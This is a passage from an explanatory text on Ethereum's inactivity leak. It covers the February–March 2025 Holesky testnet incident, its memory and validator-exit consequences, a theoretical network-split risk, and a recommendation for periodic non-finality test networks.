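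The leak lasted much longer on the Holesky test network in 2025, after a wrong setting led most validators to accept an invalid block on 24 February. CryptoSlate's *Holesky testnet revival bolsters Ethereum’s Pectra upgrade mission* reports that finality returned on 10 March. Seri-Levi, in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, explains that recording the leak's penalties added about 70 megabytes of data per epoch, which helped push computers running the Lighthouse program out of memory. This weakness had not shown up on the main network, where the leak had lasted less than an hour. The developers later cut the added data to 4 megabytes per epoch.

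According to *Holesky path forward*, about a million test validators were slashed or left the network, and processing their exits would have taken until June 2026. Nobody stood to lose real money, though.

Another danger remains theoretical. If a network failure split the validators into two groups, the inactivity leak could eventually give each group a two-thirds majority on its own version of the chain. Both conflicting versions would then become final. *Inactivity Leak unveiled* finds that validators who break the rules could make this happen sooner. eth2book describes a permanent split as an accepted outcome if nobody can repair the connection within a few weeks.

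Seri-Levi recommends running short-lived test networks without finality every quarter, every year or before each major upgrade. Keeping one running for long periods would take too much computing power and engineering time to be realistic.
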